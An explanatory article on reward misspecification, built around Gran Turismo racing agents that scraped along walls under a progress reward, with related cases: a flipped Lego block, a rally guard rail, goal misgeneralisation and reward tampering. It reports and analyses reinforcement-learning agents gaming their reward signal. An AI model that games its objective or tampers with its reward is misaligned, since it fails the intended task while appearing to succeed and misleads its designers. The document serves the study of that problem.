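# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning: the simulated race car that used the wall, and related cases

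## How a reward function can ask for the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designers write a formula for that reward, called the reward function, to represent what they want done, such as winning a game or driving a fast lap. Reward misspecification occurs when the formula differs from the designers' intention in a way that changes which behaviour scores best. An agent can then earn a high reward while behaving badly or absurdly by the designers' standards. Researchers call that behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming, and they have documented it in robot arms, video games, traffic simulations and, more recently, programs that write software.

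### A car on a track

A racing car is a convenient example because hardly anyone disputes what it should do. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to drive in a PlayStation racing simulator with realistic physics. Their goal was to complete a lap in as little time as possible.

The agent is the program that drives. The state is the car's situation at a given moment, including its position, speed and direction, and the shape of the road ahead. An agent rarely observes all of this. In Gran Turismo, it received a list of numbers that included the car's velocity and acceleration, its angle to the track's centre line, the distances to surrounding edges up to 100 metres away, the curvature of the coming stretch, and a flag for whether the car was touching a wall. An action is what the agent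 does next, in this case a steering angle and a single pedal signal from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Fuchs and colleagues used a neural network as the policy and trained it by adjusting its parameters.

At each time step the reward function gives the agent a number, $r_t$. Making each of these numbers as large as possible on its own would be a poor way to race, since braking before a corner costs speed now and saves time later. Training therefore maximises the return, the sum of present and future rewards:

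$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward is multiplied by γ once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value. With γ = 0.95, it counts for 0.6%. If the car takes ten actions a second, 100 steps are ten seconds of driving, so rewards from a corner ten seconds ahead have substantial weight in the return with γ = 0.99 but almost none with γ = 0.95.

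The reward is the only measure of driving quality used in training. If a behaviour raises the return, training makes it more frequent, even if people wouldn't consider it racing.

### Paying for distance instead of lap time

The obvious reward for a racing car is the negative of its lap time, but the car receives that reward only once per lap. The agent's fastest lap on one of the Gran Turismo tracks took about 76 seconds. At ten actions a second, that is about 760 decisions followed by a single number, which doesn't show which decisions helped. A car that cannot yet steer may never finish a lap, and so may never receive the reward. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse, as opposed to a dense reward, which arrives at every step or nearly every step.

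Fuchs and colleagues replaced the lap time with a dense reward. They projected the car's position onto the track's centre line, measured how far along that line the car had come (its course progress, $cp_t$), and paid out the gain since the previous step:

$$r_t^{\text{prog}} = cp_t - cp_{t-1}$$

This progress reward is a proxy reward, a measurable reward that designers use in place of the intended objective. It is a good proxy because a car that covers more track per minute has a shorter lap time. When the progress rewards are summed over a fixed time, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the distance the car covered. The return, however, is a discounted sum in which later rewards count less, so it matches lap time closely only when the discount factor is high enough. A lower discount factor makes it easier to trace a reward back to the action that earned it, but it also makes the agent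 favour short-term gains. This is part of the reason agents trained on progress alone scraped along the track walls instead of braking.

Sparse feedback is one reason for using proxies. Another, which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) point out in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, is that some objectives are hard to measure. A company that recommends videos might want them to improve its users' well-being, but server logs don't record well-being, so engineers optimise clicks or watch-time. Racing designers, by contrast, can measure lap times to the millisecond and check the finished agent against them, even though they did not train it on them.

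### Misspecification and hacking

Designers can use a proxy reward without making a mistake, as long as it ranks behaviours in the same order as the true objective. Doubling every reward, for example, changes all the scores but not the best policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines reward misspecification as a proxy's failure to preserve the preference ordering of the true objective. This means that, for some pair of behaviours, the designers prefer one but the proxy gives the other a higher score. An agent that learned perfectly would end up with the highest-scoring behaviour, so only the top of the ranking would matter. Real training often stops short of the top, so errors further down can matter too.

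Misspecification is a property of the reward function, whereas reward hacking is a behavior in which an agent scores well on the reward while failing the intended objective. Theorists have since formalized the idea of reward hacking. A reward function can contain a loophole that no agent ever finds, so it can be misspecified without being hacked. Reward hacking also differs from incompetence, because it looks like success in the training record. A car that spins off at the first corner fails its designers too, but it also scores badly, so they can see the failure in the record.

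*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The agent flipped the red block over so that its bottom face pointed upwards. Assuming the blocks were the same size, this put the face at roughly the height it would have had in a proper stack, and the arm did not have to pick anything up.

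### Three ways to get the reward wrong

A reward function can omit something that matters. The progress reward, for instance, has no term for damage to the car. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets and walls, and listing everything it could damage may not be feasible.

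Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with limited resources in which an agent's reward covers only some of the attributes a person cares about. They derive the conditions under which optimising any such incomplete reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. The limit on resources matters because, once the agent has made all the gains that require no trade-off, it can increase the rewarded attributes only by reducing the others. The result does not show that every omission ends in disaster, since it depends on those conditions and on optimisation without end.

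A reward function can also include everything relevant but weigh it wrongly. Suppose the racing designers add a penalty for using fuel. If the penalty is too small, the agent wastes fuel, and if it is too large, the best policy is to stay parked. Pan and colleagues call this misweighting. Mathematically, an omission is a weight of zero, so the vase case could also count as misweighting. The distinction still matters in practice, because a designer who forgot about vases does not know there is a weight to adjust.

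Finally, designers can choose the right goal for a reward function but measure it badly. If they measured the car's progress by wheel rotation, the agent could earn reward by spinning its wheels in place. The Lego reward had this problem because height off the floor was a poor measure of stacking. Pan and colleagues distinguish two versions of the problem, with examples from road traffic. In one, the designer uses the wrong quantity to represent a concept, such as measuring congestion by average vehicle speed instead of average commute time. In the other, the designer measures over too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

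A flawed measure of success can seem reliable until somebody optimises it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that, in ordinary use, is more successful the more bleach it uses. If its designer rewards it for using bleach, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. This is a case of Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

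Some real cases fit more than one category. Pan and colleagues tested a simulated pandemic policy whose reward ignored political cost. They classed this as a wrongly chosen quantity, but it could equally be classed as an omission.

### Two neighbouring failures

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) separates this failure from specification gaming because the feedback during training contained no error. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent only for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

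An agent can also interfere with the mechanism that produces the reward, for example by rewriting the reward function's code or corrupting the code's inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward tampering and does not count gaming a reward function as a form of it. A car therefore tampers with its reward if it edits the stored progress figure, but not if it exploits the progress formula, which is reward hacking.

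### Where the terms come from

The usual reference for "reward hacking" is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which treats it as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Amodei and colleagues use the term for cases where a clever, easy solution maximises the formal objective but perverts the designer's intent. They draw the boundaries differently from later writers, counting tampering, under the older name "wireheading", as a kind of reward hacking and putting the broken vase under a separate heading, negative side effects.

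They also argued that bad reward functions have general causes, in response to the objection that each is one designer's mistake and can be fixed by writing a better one. Agents perceive only part of what the reward should measure, complicated programs contain bugs, and a reward that refers to an abstract concept may depend on a learned model that an agent can fool. If these causes are general, they deserve study in their own right.

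Evidence for that reply was scattered across papers, blog posts and several partial lists until April 2018, when Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged the lists into one. The combined list started with 30 examples and had grown to around 60 by April 2020, when DeepMind published its article on specification gaming. Sixty loopholes are harder to dismiss than one, which tends to look obvious in hindsight and easy to close. But the list can't show how often reward functions fail, because people don't submit the ones that worked.

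The terminology has kept shifting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls the problem "goal misspecification" or "outer alignment" failure, and points out that a system can have a misspecified goal and also misgeneralise. Older writing uses "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" almost interchangeably, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) associates "reward hacking" with exploits that a model learns during training and reserves "deployment-time specification gaming" for exploits of a flawed task description during use.

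Some of the best-known examples involve bugs in simulators. One simulated robot that should have learned to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem was the designers' false assumption about the simulator's physics, rather than the bug itself. The designers most likely didn't realize they were making that assumption. An engineer can learn little about real legs from this example, but the designers of a real traffic-routing system could just as unknowingly assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. Better simulators would not prevent that kind of mistake.

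Krakovna and colleagues make a persuasive argument, but they stretch the notion of misspecification by counting the training environment as part of the task specification. By their definition, a task with a flawless reward formula is still misspecified if the simulator is faulty. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a newer collection of 26 cases, separates agents that game a training signal from agents that break constraints the developers believed the environment imposed. This distinction is useful to whoever has to repair the system, because the first problem requires a new reward formula and the second requires a new simulator.

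A surprising solution can be a good one. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that broke with centuries of human practice and helped it win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum of unexpected solutions, and they concede that they have no objective way to tell good solutions from bad ones.

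## The racing agents that ground along the wall

A car that scrapes along a wall instead of braking could fall at either end of that spectrum. If this slows the car down, the agent has failed at racing. But if it saves time, the agent has raced well by a method its designers didn't want, and the fault is that they never wrote a rule against it. Fuchs and colleagues saw their Gran Turismo Sport agents do this, and they describe it in one sentence. How much we can conclude from that sentence depends on what they built and measured.

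### Eighty cars on four consoles

The researchers had no access to the game's code or physics model. The game ran on PlayStation 4 consoles, and their program, on a desktop computer, read the cars' states over a network cable and sent back driving commands. They could not speed up or pause the game, so an hour of driving took an hour to collect. To collect experience faster, they ran 20 cars on each of four consoles and pooled the data from all 80.

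Each round of training lasted 100 seconds. The cars started at 100 km/h, spaced evenly around the track so they would rarely interfere with one another. The game updated its physics 60 times a second, but during training the agent issued ten commands a second to reduce the load on the consoles. In the final tests, with one car on the track, the researchers raised this to 60 commands a second.

The agent received only the list of numbers described earlier, with no image of the road. Thirteen were distances to the track's edges, one every 15 degrees across the front of the car, and ten gave the track's curvature up to 2.8 seconds ahead at the car's current speed. The list also included the agent's previous steering command. The agent could turn the front wheels up to 30 degrees either way, and the game changed gear automatically. Throttle and brake shared one signal because recordings of expert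 players showed that fast drivers don't press both at once.

These inputs are enough for an agent to learn when to brake. The finished agent starts to slow down about 100 metres before a hairpin bend on the hardest track. Assuming the wall-grinding agents had the same inputs, they also had enough information to brake for the bend, but they failed to do so after learning from a different reward.

### From no penalty to a penalty on speed

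With the progress reward alone, the trained policies "did not brake and simply grinded along the track's walls in sharp curves". Fuchs and his co-authors blame the short-term bias that comes with discounting. They report discount factors of 0.982 for the faster of their two cars and 0.98 for the slower. At ten decisions a second, these factors halve the value of a reward that is about 3.8 and 3.4 seconds away, respectively.

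They then tried subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever the car touched a wall. Depending on the size of the penalty, the agent either carried on as before or braked fully and stood still, which earned no reward for progress but avoided the penalty.

They do not list the fixed penalties they tried. The game runs only in real time, so a single run took days and they could not search widely over training settings. These penalties failed in opposite directions, but some intermediate value might have worked, so they did not show that every fixed penalty must fail.

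The version they kept makes the penalty grow with the square of the car's speed:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{prog}} - \begin{cases} c_w \lVert \mathbf{v}_t \rVert^2 & \text{if the car is touching a wall} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_t^{\text{prog}}$ is the progress reward, $\mathbf{v}_t$ is the car's velocity, and $c_w$ is a weight set to 0.0005. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a car that touches the wall at twice the speed receives four times the penalty. The researchers justify this penalty by the game's physics, in which a car that hits a wall loses acceleration according to its kinetic energy.

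The penalty is smaller than the reward for progress. Suppose the formula measures distance in metres and speed in metres per second. A car doing 180 km/h, or 50 metres per second, gains about 5 points for progress in a tenth of a second and loses 1.25 points if it is touching a wall. At 72 km/h it gains 2 points and loses 0.2. The agent therefore has a net gain on any single step of scraping, and it avoids the wall only if clean driving earns more over the whole stretch.

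### Faster than every human on record

With this reward, the agent learned to brake for bends and to take them as racing drivers do, entering from the outside edge, cutting close to the inside and moving back out. The researchers tested it in three settings, for which the game's maker supplied the personal best laps of everyone who had entered past online competitions. Settings A and B use the same track, while setting C has long straights and very tight turns.

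| Setting | Car | Agent's lap | Fastest human lap | Human drivers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Audi TT Cup '16 | 1:15.913 | 1:16.062 | 52,303 | 0.149 s |
| B | Mazda Demio XD Turing '15 | 1:39.408 | 1:39.445 | 28,083 | 0.037 s |
| C | Audi TT Cup '16 | 2:06.701 | 2:07.319 | 52,335 | 0.618 s |

The median human lap in setting A was 1:22.300, and the game's built-in computer driver needed 1:26.899. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers let the agent move its controls only as fast as a person can move a steering wheel and pedals. This limit barely changed the agent's lap times.

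The researchers trained three agents from different random starting points in setting A. Each beat the fastest human after 56 to 73 hours of training, in which the agents drove about 946,000 kilometres on average. Over ten laps, the standard deviation of the agent's lap times was 15 milliseconds, compared with 480 for a human driver from the top 1%. A game update in April 2020 changed the Audi's handling, so the researchers trained again under the new physics, and the agent beat the fastest of a new set of 71,005 drivers by 0.089 seconds.

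These results clearly show that the final reward was good enough for its purpose, though a slightly different weight on the wall penalty might have produced a faster lap.

### Did the wall make laps faster?

All of these lap times come from agents trained with the speed-squared penalty. Fuchs and colleagues don't report lap times for the agents that ground along the walls, how many such agents they trained, or how long those agents spent in contact. They found that without a penalty, the progress reward produced cars that used the walls instead of the brakes, but they don't conclude that this made the laps faster.

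Their explanation suggests, if anything, that scraping along the wall could lengthen the lap. It could still raise the discounted return if discounting made the agents undervalue the speed they would carry out of a bend.

A car certainly loses time when it touches a wall by accident. When the researchers gave the finished agent's tyres more grip than it had trained with, it misjudged two bends, brushed the inside edge and lost 0.1 seconds. When they delayed its reactions by 100 milliseconds, it braked too late for the sharpest bend, touched the wall and lost 1.4 seconds over the lap. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, it hit the edges often and lost more than six seconds. Part of that loss comes from the delay itself, which also pushes the car off its best line. An expert player they invited to race said that if he tried the agent's line, he would nearly always touch a wall and ruin his lap.

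But all of these drivers were attempting a clean lap and hit the wall by accident. A driver who plans to lean on the wall can enter the bend faster and at a better angle, so these accidents are little evidence of how well that would work.

The nearest thing to a primary source for the stronger claim is *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Imamura, Seno and colleagues (2021). They trained an agent to drive from screen images, with the Mazda on the same track as in setting B, and used the same reward formula. They write that its wall penalty stops the policy from learning "a more efficient time-saving strategy by hitting a wall". They thus state plainly that hitting the wall saves time, but they give no measurement. They may have watched agents do it, since the earlier team thanks two of them for help and discussions, or they may equally have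 been paraphrasing the earlier result.

There seems to be no published lap time for a Gran Turismo agent that used the walls. Researchers could easily make the comparison by training one agent without the penalty and one with it, then timing both.

The diagnosis depends on whether grinding along the wall was slow or fast. If it was slow, the progress reward had diverged from lap time, and a higher discount factor might have fixed the problem without any mention of walls. If it was fast, the progress reward tracked lap time as intended, and bringing it closer to lap time would only have encouraged the behaviour. The designers would then have needed a separate rule against touching walls, because their stated goal, the shortest possible lap, did not include one.

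The comparison exists for a different shortcut, cutting corners. Sony's later racing agent, GT Sophy, earns a similar progress reward and is penalized for leaving the track. Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) includes a chart of lap times for an agent trained without the off-track penalty on the game's version of the Le Mans circuit. That agent lapped faster by cutting corners, but the game's rules would have given it a 28-second penalty for the cuts.

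### The guard rail in a rally game

Two years before the Gran Turismo work, a French team encountered a similar problem in another game and reported some measurements of it. In *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues trained an agent to drive in World Rally Championship 6, on tracks through snow, mountains and coast. The agent received its speed and a small image of the road, and it controlled the steering, accelerator, brake and handbrake.

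They began with a reward that earlier researchers had used in a simpler racing game, computed from the car's speed and the angle between its heading and the road. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a review of published driving rewards, restates it as the car's speed along the centre line of the road. Multiplying that speed by the length of a time step gives the distance gained along the centre line, so this reward is almost the same as the progress reward. The review also gives a discount factor of 0.99 at 30 decisions a second, so a reward 2.3 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one. This is an even shorter horizon than in Gran Turismo.

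The reward could not stop the car from sliding along the guard rail. Jaritz and colleagues point out that this makes sense, since the rail follows the road: a car pressed against it is still heading in the right direction. Their remedy was to subtract the car's distance from the middle of the road:

$$R = v(\cos\alpha - d)$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\alpha$ the angle between the car and the road, and $d$ the distance from the middle. On a single track, the agent with the original reward averaged 106.3 km/h and hit something 9.2 times per kilometre. With the distance term, the average fell to 91.4 km/h and the hits to 2.3 per kilometre.

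The agent that hit things was 16% faster, but the collisions may not be the reason. The new term penalises the car whenever it is away from the middle of the road, whether or not it touches anything. Racing drivers use the full width of the road to straighten out bends, and Jaritz's team noticed that their agents took poor lines because they always tried to return to the centre. This could account for some or all of the lost speed. The count of hits also includes obstacles other than the rail, and the comparison uses average speed rather than lap time.

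Another of their observations is evidence against the idea that contact is fast. In their main experiment, on three tracks, the reward included no penalty for collisions, yet collisions became rarer as training went on. They explain that a hit slows the car, which lowers a reward based on speed. The decline stopped at 5.44 hits per kilometre, though they add that the best human players of the game also hit things.

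The rally penalty keeps the car off the wall by ruling out most of the road, including the racing line. The Gran Turismo penalty applies only on contact, so the car can still pass within centimetres of the wall. This difference matters a good deal because the fastest line in racing runs along the edges of the track.

Yosh, a hobbyist and YouTuber, had the same kind of trouble when he trained a bot to play the game Trackmania. *This AI-Driven Trackmania Bot Can't Be Beat* (Shaw, 2023) reports that the bot smashed into walls for short-term reward until he had adjusted his code many times.

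### Wall penalties in later racing agents

Every later Gran Turismo agent described here also has a wall penalty, and the penalties have mostly grown heavier. In *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a car to pass five slower opponents. They kept the speed-squared formula but used a weight of 0.005 for overtaking, ten times the original, and doubled it for one agent in the last stage of training. Even that agent, on its fastest run, hit the wall and other cars more than an expert human did. This doesn't show that the larger penalty was useless, because passing cars at speed leaves less room and the reward also encouraged the agent to gain on its opponents.

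According to Sony AI, GT Sophy's designers made its barrier penalty also depend on speed, to discourage high-speed contact. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) compares machine-written rewards with the standard GT Sophy reward, which still included the penalty.

Two recent agents that drive from camera images were trained with a different formula for the wall penalty, chosen for a different reason. Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, trained an agent that beat the best of more than 130,000 human players in each of three time trials in Gran Turismo 7. Their penalty is the time spent touching a wall since the last step, multiplied by the car's speed and by a weight of 10. They write that it is meant to keep the agent from "exploiting walls to quickly change its direction of movement".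 Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, extended the work to races against 19 other cars. They use the same formula for the same reason, with a weight of 20.

The weights in the two formulas aren't directly comparable, but the size of each penalty relative to progress is. Let $v$ be the speed, $\Delta t$ the length of a step and $\lambda$ the weight in the newer formula. If the car touches the wall throughout a step while moving along the track, its progress is $v\,\Delta t$, and the ratios of penalty to progress are

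$$\frac{c_w v^2}{v\,\Delta t} = \frac{c_w v}{\Delta t} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\lambda v\,\Delta t}{v\,\Delta t} = \lambda$$

The ratio rises with speed under the older formula but is the same at every speed under the newer one. The table gives the ratio at 180 km/h for 0.1-second steps, assuming all the formulas use metres and seconds.

| Agent | Penalty grows with | Weight | Penalty divided by progress at 180 km/h |
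|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs and colleagues | speed squared | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Song and colleagues | speed squared | 0.005, later 0.01 | 2.5, later 5 |
| Vasco and colleagues | contact time × speed | 10 | 10 |
| Lee and colleagues | contact time × speed | 20 | 20 |

On these assumptions, the original agent kept three quarters of its progress reward while scraping along a wall at speed, whereas the newest one loses twenty times what it gains. Part of the increase in the penalty may reflect the harder task of racing in traffic, but it also suggests that later designers wanted contact to be a clear loss at every step rather than just a smaller gain.

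A penalty in a reward function is only indirect evidence that agents would misbehave without it, because designers often carry terms over from earlier work. In *Self-Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Superbike Racing in Simulation*, Ghisi, Essenziale and colleagues (2026) include a wall penalty for racing motorcycles and credit it to the original Gran Turismo agent. They call it a penalty on kinetic energy, though their formula uses speed rather than speed squared. With the penalty in place, their bikes recorded no wall collisions in the main tests. But a motorcycle that hits a wall is likely to fall over, which ends the attempt, so the penalty may have little effect.

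The camera-driven agents offer somewhat stronger evidence, since their designers name a specific exploit. They also used a discount factor of 0.9896, with which a reward 6.6 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one. If a short horizon fully explained the wall-grinding, nearly doubling it should have made the penalty less necessary, yet the penalty weights went up. But in the ablation tests they describe, Vasco and colleagues retrained the agent with parts of its inputs and training method removed or altered and kept the wall penalty in place, so the tests don't show whether the agent would have gone back to the walls without it.

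The accounts also differ on why the agents hit the walls. In the original, it was because they did not brake, whereas in the later ones the wall helps the car turn. The later explanation sounds more like a technique than a lapse, and it fits the claim by Imamura and colleagues that hitting the wall saves time. However, the accounts that describe the wall as useful to the driver are not independent, because Takuma Seno and Kenta Kawamoto of Sony co-authored all three papers.

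## Why hitting the wall can pay

An agent could prefer the wall to the brakes because discounting gives too little weight to the reward it loses after the bend, in which case a higher discount factor should help. Hitting the wall could also be faster overall, and then the designers need a separate rule against it.

Fuchs and colleagues, who blame discounting, introduce the wall penalty as a counterweight to it, with no mention of racing etiquette.

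### A bend whose cost arrives late

With γ = 0.98, the weights on all present and future rewards add up to 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. A steady reward of 1 per step is therefore worth 50, as if the agent counted the next 50 steps in full and ignored everything later. These 50 steps are the effective horizon, which lasts 5 seconds at ten steps a second.

Suppose a car reaches a sharp bend at 40 metres per second and can either brake or scrape round along the wall. For the first 20 steps, the scraping car covers 1 metre more per step than the braking car. It then leaves the bend more slowly and covers 0.3 metres less per step for the next 80 steps. After these 100 steps, or ten seconds, it has gained 20 metres and lost 24, which puts it 4 metres behind, or roughly a tenth of a second at racing speed. The numbers are invented, but the discounting explanation requires this pattern of an early gain followed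 by a larger loss.

The agent compares discounted sums instead:

$$\text{wall's early lead} = \sum_{k=0}^{19}\gamma^k \qquad\qquad \text{braking's later lead} = 0.3\sum_{k=20}^{99}\gamma^k$$

| Discount factor | Wall's early lead | Braking's later lead | Better choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 (slower Gran Turismo car) | 16.6 | 8.0 | Wall |
| 0.982 (faster Gran Turismo car) | 16.9 | 8.9 | Wall |
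| 0.9896 (later camera-driven agents) | 18.1 | 13.3 | Wall |
| 0.9963 | 19.3 | 19.3 | Equal |
| 1 (no discounting) | 20 | 24 | Braking |

With either of the original discount factors, the agent strongly prefers hitting the wall, even though braking gives the better lap. It switches to braking only when the discount factor is near 0.996, a horizon of about 27 seconds. The camera-driven agents have a longer horizon but would still choose the wall here, so the discounting explanation is consistent with their designers keeping a wall penalty.

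Many problems have a switching point like this. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that any decision problem with finitely many states and actions has a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which every policy that maximises the discounted return also maximises the long-run average reward. For problems that end after a limited number of steps, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a policy which remains best as γ approaches 1 also maximises the undiscounted sum of rewards, and that a finite set of such problems shares one threshold, the highest of their individual thresholds. By analogy, a racing agent needs a discount factor high enough for the most demanding bend on the track. But a designer can't get that value from these results, and a racing game falls outside the finite case because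 its positions and speeds are continuous.

Below the threshold, the best discounted policy may never reach the goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row and a goal at the far end. The five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, while staying near the start costs 1 point per step forever. Without discounting, the trip costs 15 points and the cost of staying grows without limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip costs 11.4 points and staying costs 10, so the best policy is to stay.

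Researchers can overlook the mismatch if they track only the discounted return, but a second measure can reveal it. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that researchers usually report undiscounted totals for Atari agents, although most of these agents maximise a discounted return. In racing, the undiscounted score is lap time. If an agent's discounted return keeps rising but its lap times stop improving, its horizon may well be too short.

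Lengthening the horizon also makes the reward signal noisier, which is why Fuchs and colleagues discounted future rewards in the first place.

Whether a horizon of a given number of seconds is short or long depends on how much of the track the car covers in that time. In *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality*, Chisari, Liniger and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to drive a 1:43 scale remote-controlled car. It made 100 decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.99, which gave it a horizon of one second. The track had 13 turns in 18 metres, and the car could exceed 3 metres per second, so it could pass two turns within that horizon. On a full-size track, a 5-second horizon may end halfway down the straight after a bend, before the car has benefited fully from a faster exit.

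### A second fault behind a short horizon

A fault elsewhere in the reward can also be mistaken for the effect of a short horizon. Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026), in *Planning or Learning*, trained agents to schedule repairs for six machine bearings that shared one maintenance crew. Without repairs, the bearings failed after 515 to 2,803 time steps. The agents tended towards never repairing anything when the bearings' lifetimes exceeded the discount horizon, and multiplying the failure penalty during training had almost no effect on this.

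Another reason for the neglect is that the cost formula adds 1 point per step for each running bearing and nothing for a failed one. In a run of 8,000 steps, leaving even the longest-lived bearing broken after its first failure avoids about 5,200 points. That is more than every failure penalty the researchers tried except the largest, 10,000 points. So with most of these penalties, an agent with no discounting would have good reason to let the bearings fail, and a longer horizon could make the neglect worse. The remedy would be to penalize lost production or to stop penalizing operation.

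### Why the wall penalty depends on speed

Fuchs and colleagues left the discount factor low and changed the reward. In the invented bend, their speed-squared penalty subtracts 0.0005 × 40² = 0.8 points per step from the scraping car's reward, assuming speed is in metres per second. The car's early lead shrinks from 1 point per step to 0.2, and its discounted total falls from 16.6 to 3.3. The agent now brakes because the discounted total for braking is still 8.0.

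A fixed penalty above about 0.52 points per step would also make braking the better choice in this bend, but one above 1 point can hinder learning early in training. At that stage, an agent cannot yet take a bend cleanly and may get round only by creeping along the wall at, say, 10 metres per second, which earns 1 point per step for progress. The fixed penalty turns this into a loss, while a car that stops clear of the wall earns zero. Stopping is then the best behaviour the agent has found, and a stationary car learns nothing about the next bend. The speed-squared penalty subtracts only 0.05 points per step at this speed, so the agent keeps almost all its reward for moving.

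By these numbers, a fixed penalty between 0.52 and 1 would work for both drivers. But a beginner at 5 metres per second earns only 0.5 points per step, so any fixed penalty large enough to deter the expert would make this beginner stop. This is consistent with the results of Fuchs and colleagues, whose agents ignored a weak fixed penalty and stood still under a strong one. The speed-squared penalty at 5 metres per second is about 0.01, far less than the beginner earns per step.

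Still, an agent does not always learn to stay parked when the penalty outweighs the reward for progress. In Vasco and colleagues' formula, the penalty for contact is ten times the reward for progress at any speed. An untrained agent that scrapes along the wall at 10 metres per second loses a net 9 points per step and would score higher by stopping, yet their agents learned to beat the best human players. Chisari and colleagues gave their agent a fixed −0.01 instead of its progress reward on any step that broke a limit. Standing still scored higher than that, but their agent also learned to race.

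The risk that an agent learns to use the wall probably depends on how soon it discovers clean driving. Chisari's team started each attempt from a random state and ended it after six seconds at most, which gave the agent many chances to discover it. But the Gran Turismo cars also started at speed and at different points on the track, so starting positions cannot be the whole explanation.

### When the wall is the faster way round

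The other explanation has nothing to do with discounting. A car of mass $m$ that follows a curve of radius $r$ at speed $v$ needs a sideways force of $mv^2/r$. On a flat road its tyres can supply at most $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ measures their grip and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the tyres alone can hold the curve:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g r}$$

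The wall on the outside of a bend pushes a car inwards, so a car leaning on it can corner faster than its tyres' grip alone would allow. But friction against the wall slows the car.

Take a half-circle with a radius of 50 metres and a tyre grip of 1.0. The tyres alone allow 22.1 metres per second, so the grip-limited car needs 7.1 seconds for the 157 metres. A second car enters along the wall at 30 metres per second. Its tyres supply all the sideways force they can, and the wall supplies the rest, $N = m(v^2/r - \mu g)$. With a wall friction coefficient $k$ of 0.3 and no drive from the engine, the car slows at the rate

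$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -k\left(\frac{v^2}{r} - \mu g\right)$$

After it has turned through an angle $\theta$ (in radians), its speed satisfies

$$v^2 = v_{\max}^2 + \left(v_0^2 - v_{\max}^2\right)e^{-2k\theta}$$

where $v_0$ is the entry speed. The car drops from 30 to 23.5 metres per second by the end of the half-circle. Adding up the time over the whole arc gives 6.1 seconds, a second less than the grip-limited car, and the wall car also leaves the bend faster. In this model the wall costs nothing later on, so a higher discount factor would not make the agent brake.

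The original wall penalty might not have been enough either. It would subtract about 20 points from this car's reward over the bend. By the time the grip-limited car finishes the half-circle, the wall car is about 23.5 metres ahead, which is worth 23.5 points of progress, so it still gains about 3.5 points by hitting the wall. The penalty weight that Song and colleagues later used for overtaking was ten times larger and would subtract about 200 points, far more than the car gains in progress.

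But the model treats the car as a point that slides smoothly into contact, and it gives the other driver a poor line. Correcting for this changes the result:

| Assumption added | Wall car compared with the other car |
|---|---|
| Both follow the same arc | 1.0 s faster |
| The other car must brake from 30 m/s before the bend | 1.1 s faster |
| The other car uses the full width of a 10-metre road | 0.3 s faster |
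| The wall car strikes the wall at 20 degrees | 0.3 s slower |

A driver who uses the full width of the road can start turning 10 metres before the bend, touch the inside edge halfway round and finish 10 metres past the end of the bend. The radius is still 50 metres, but the car avoids 20 metres of straight road that the wall car has to cover.

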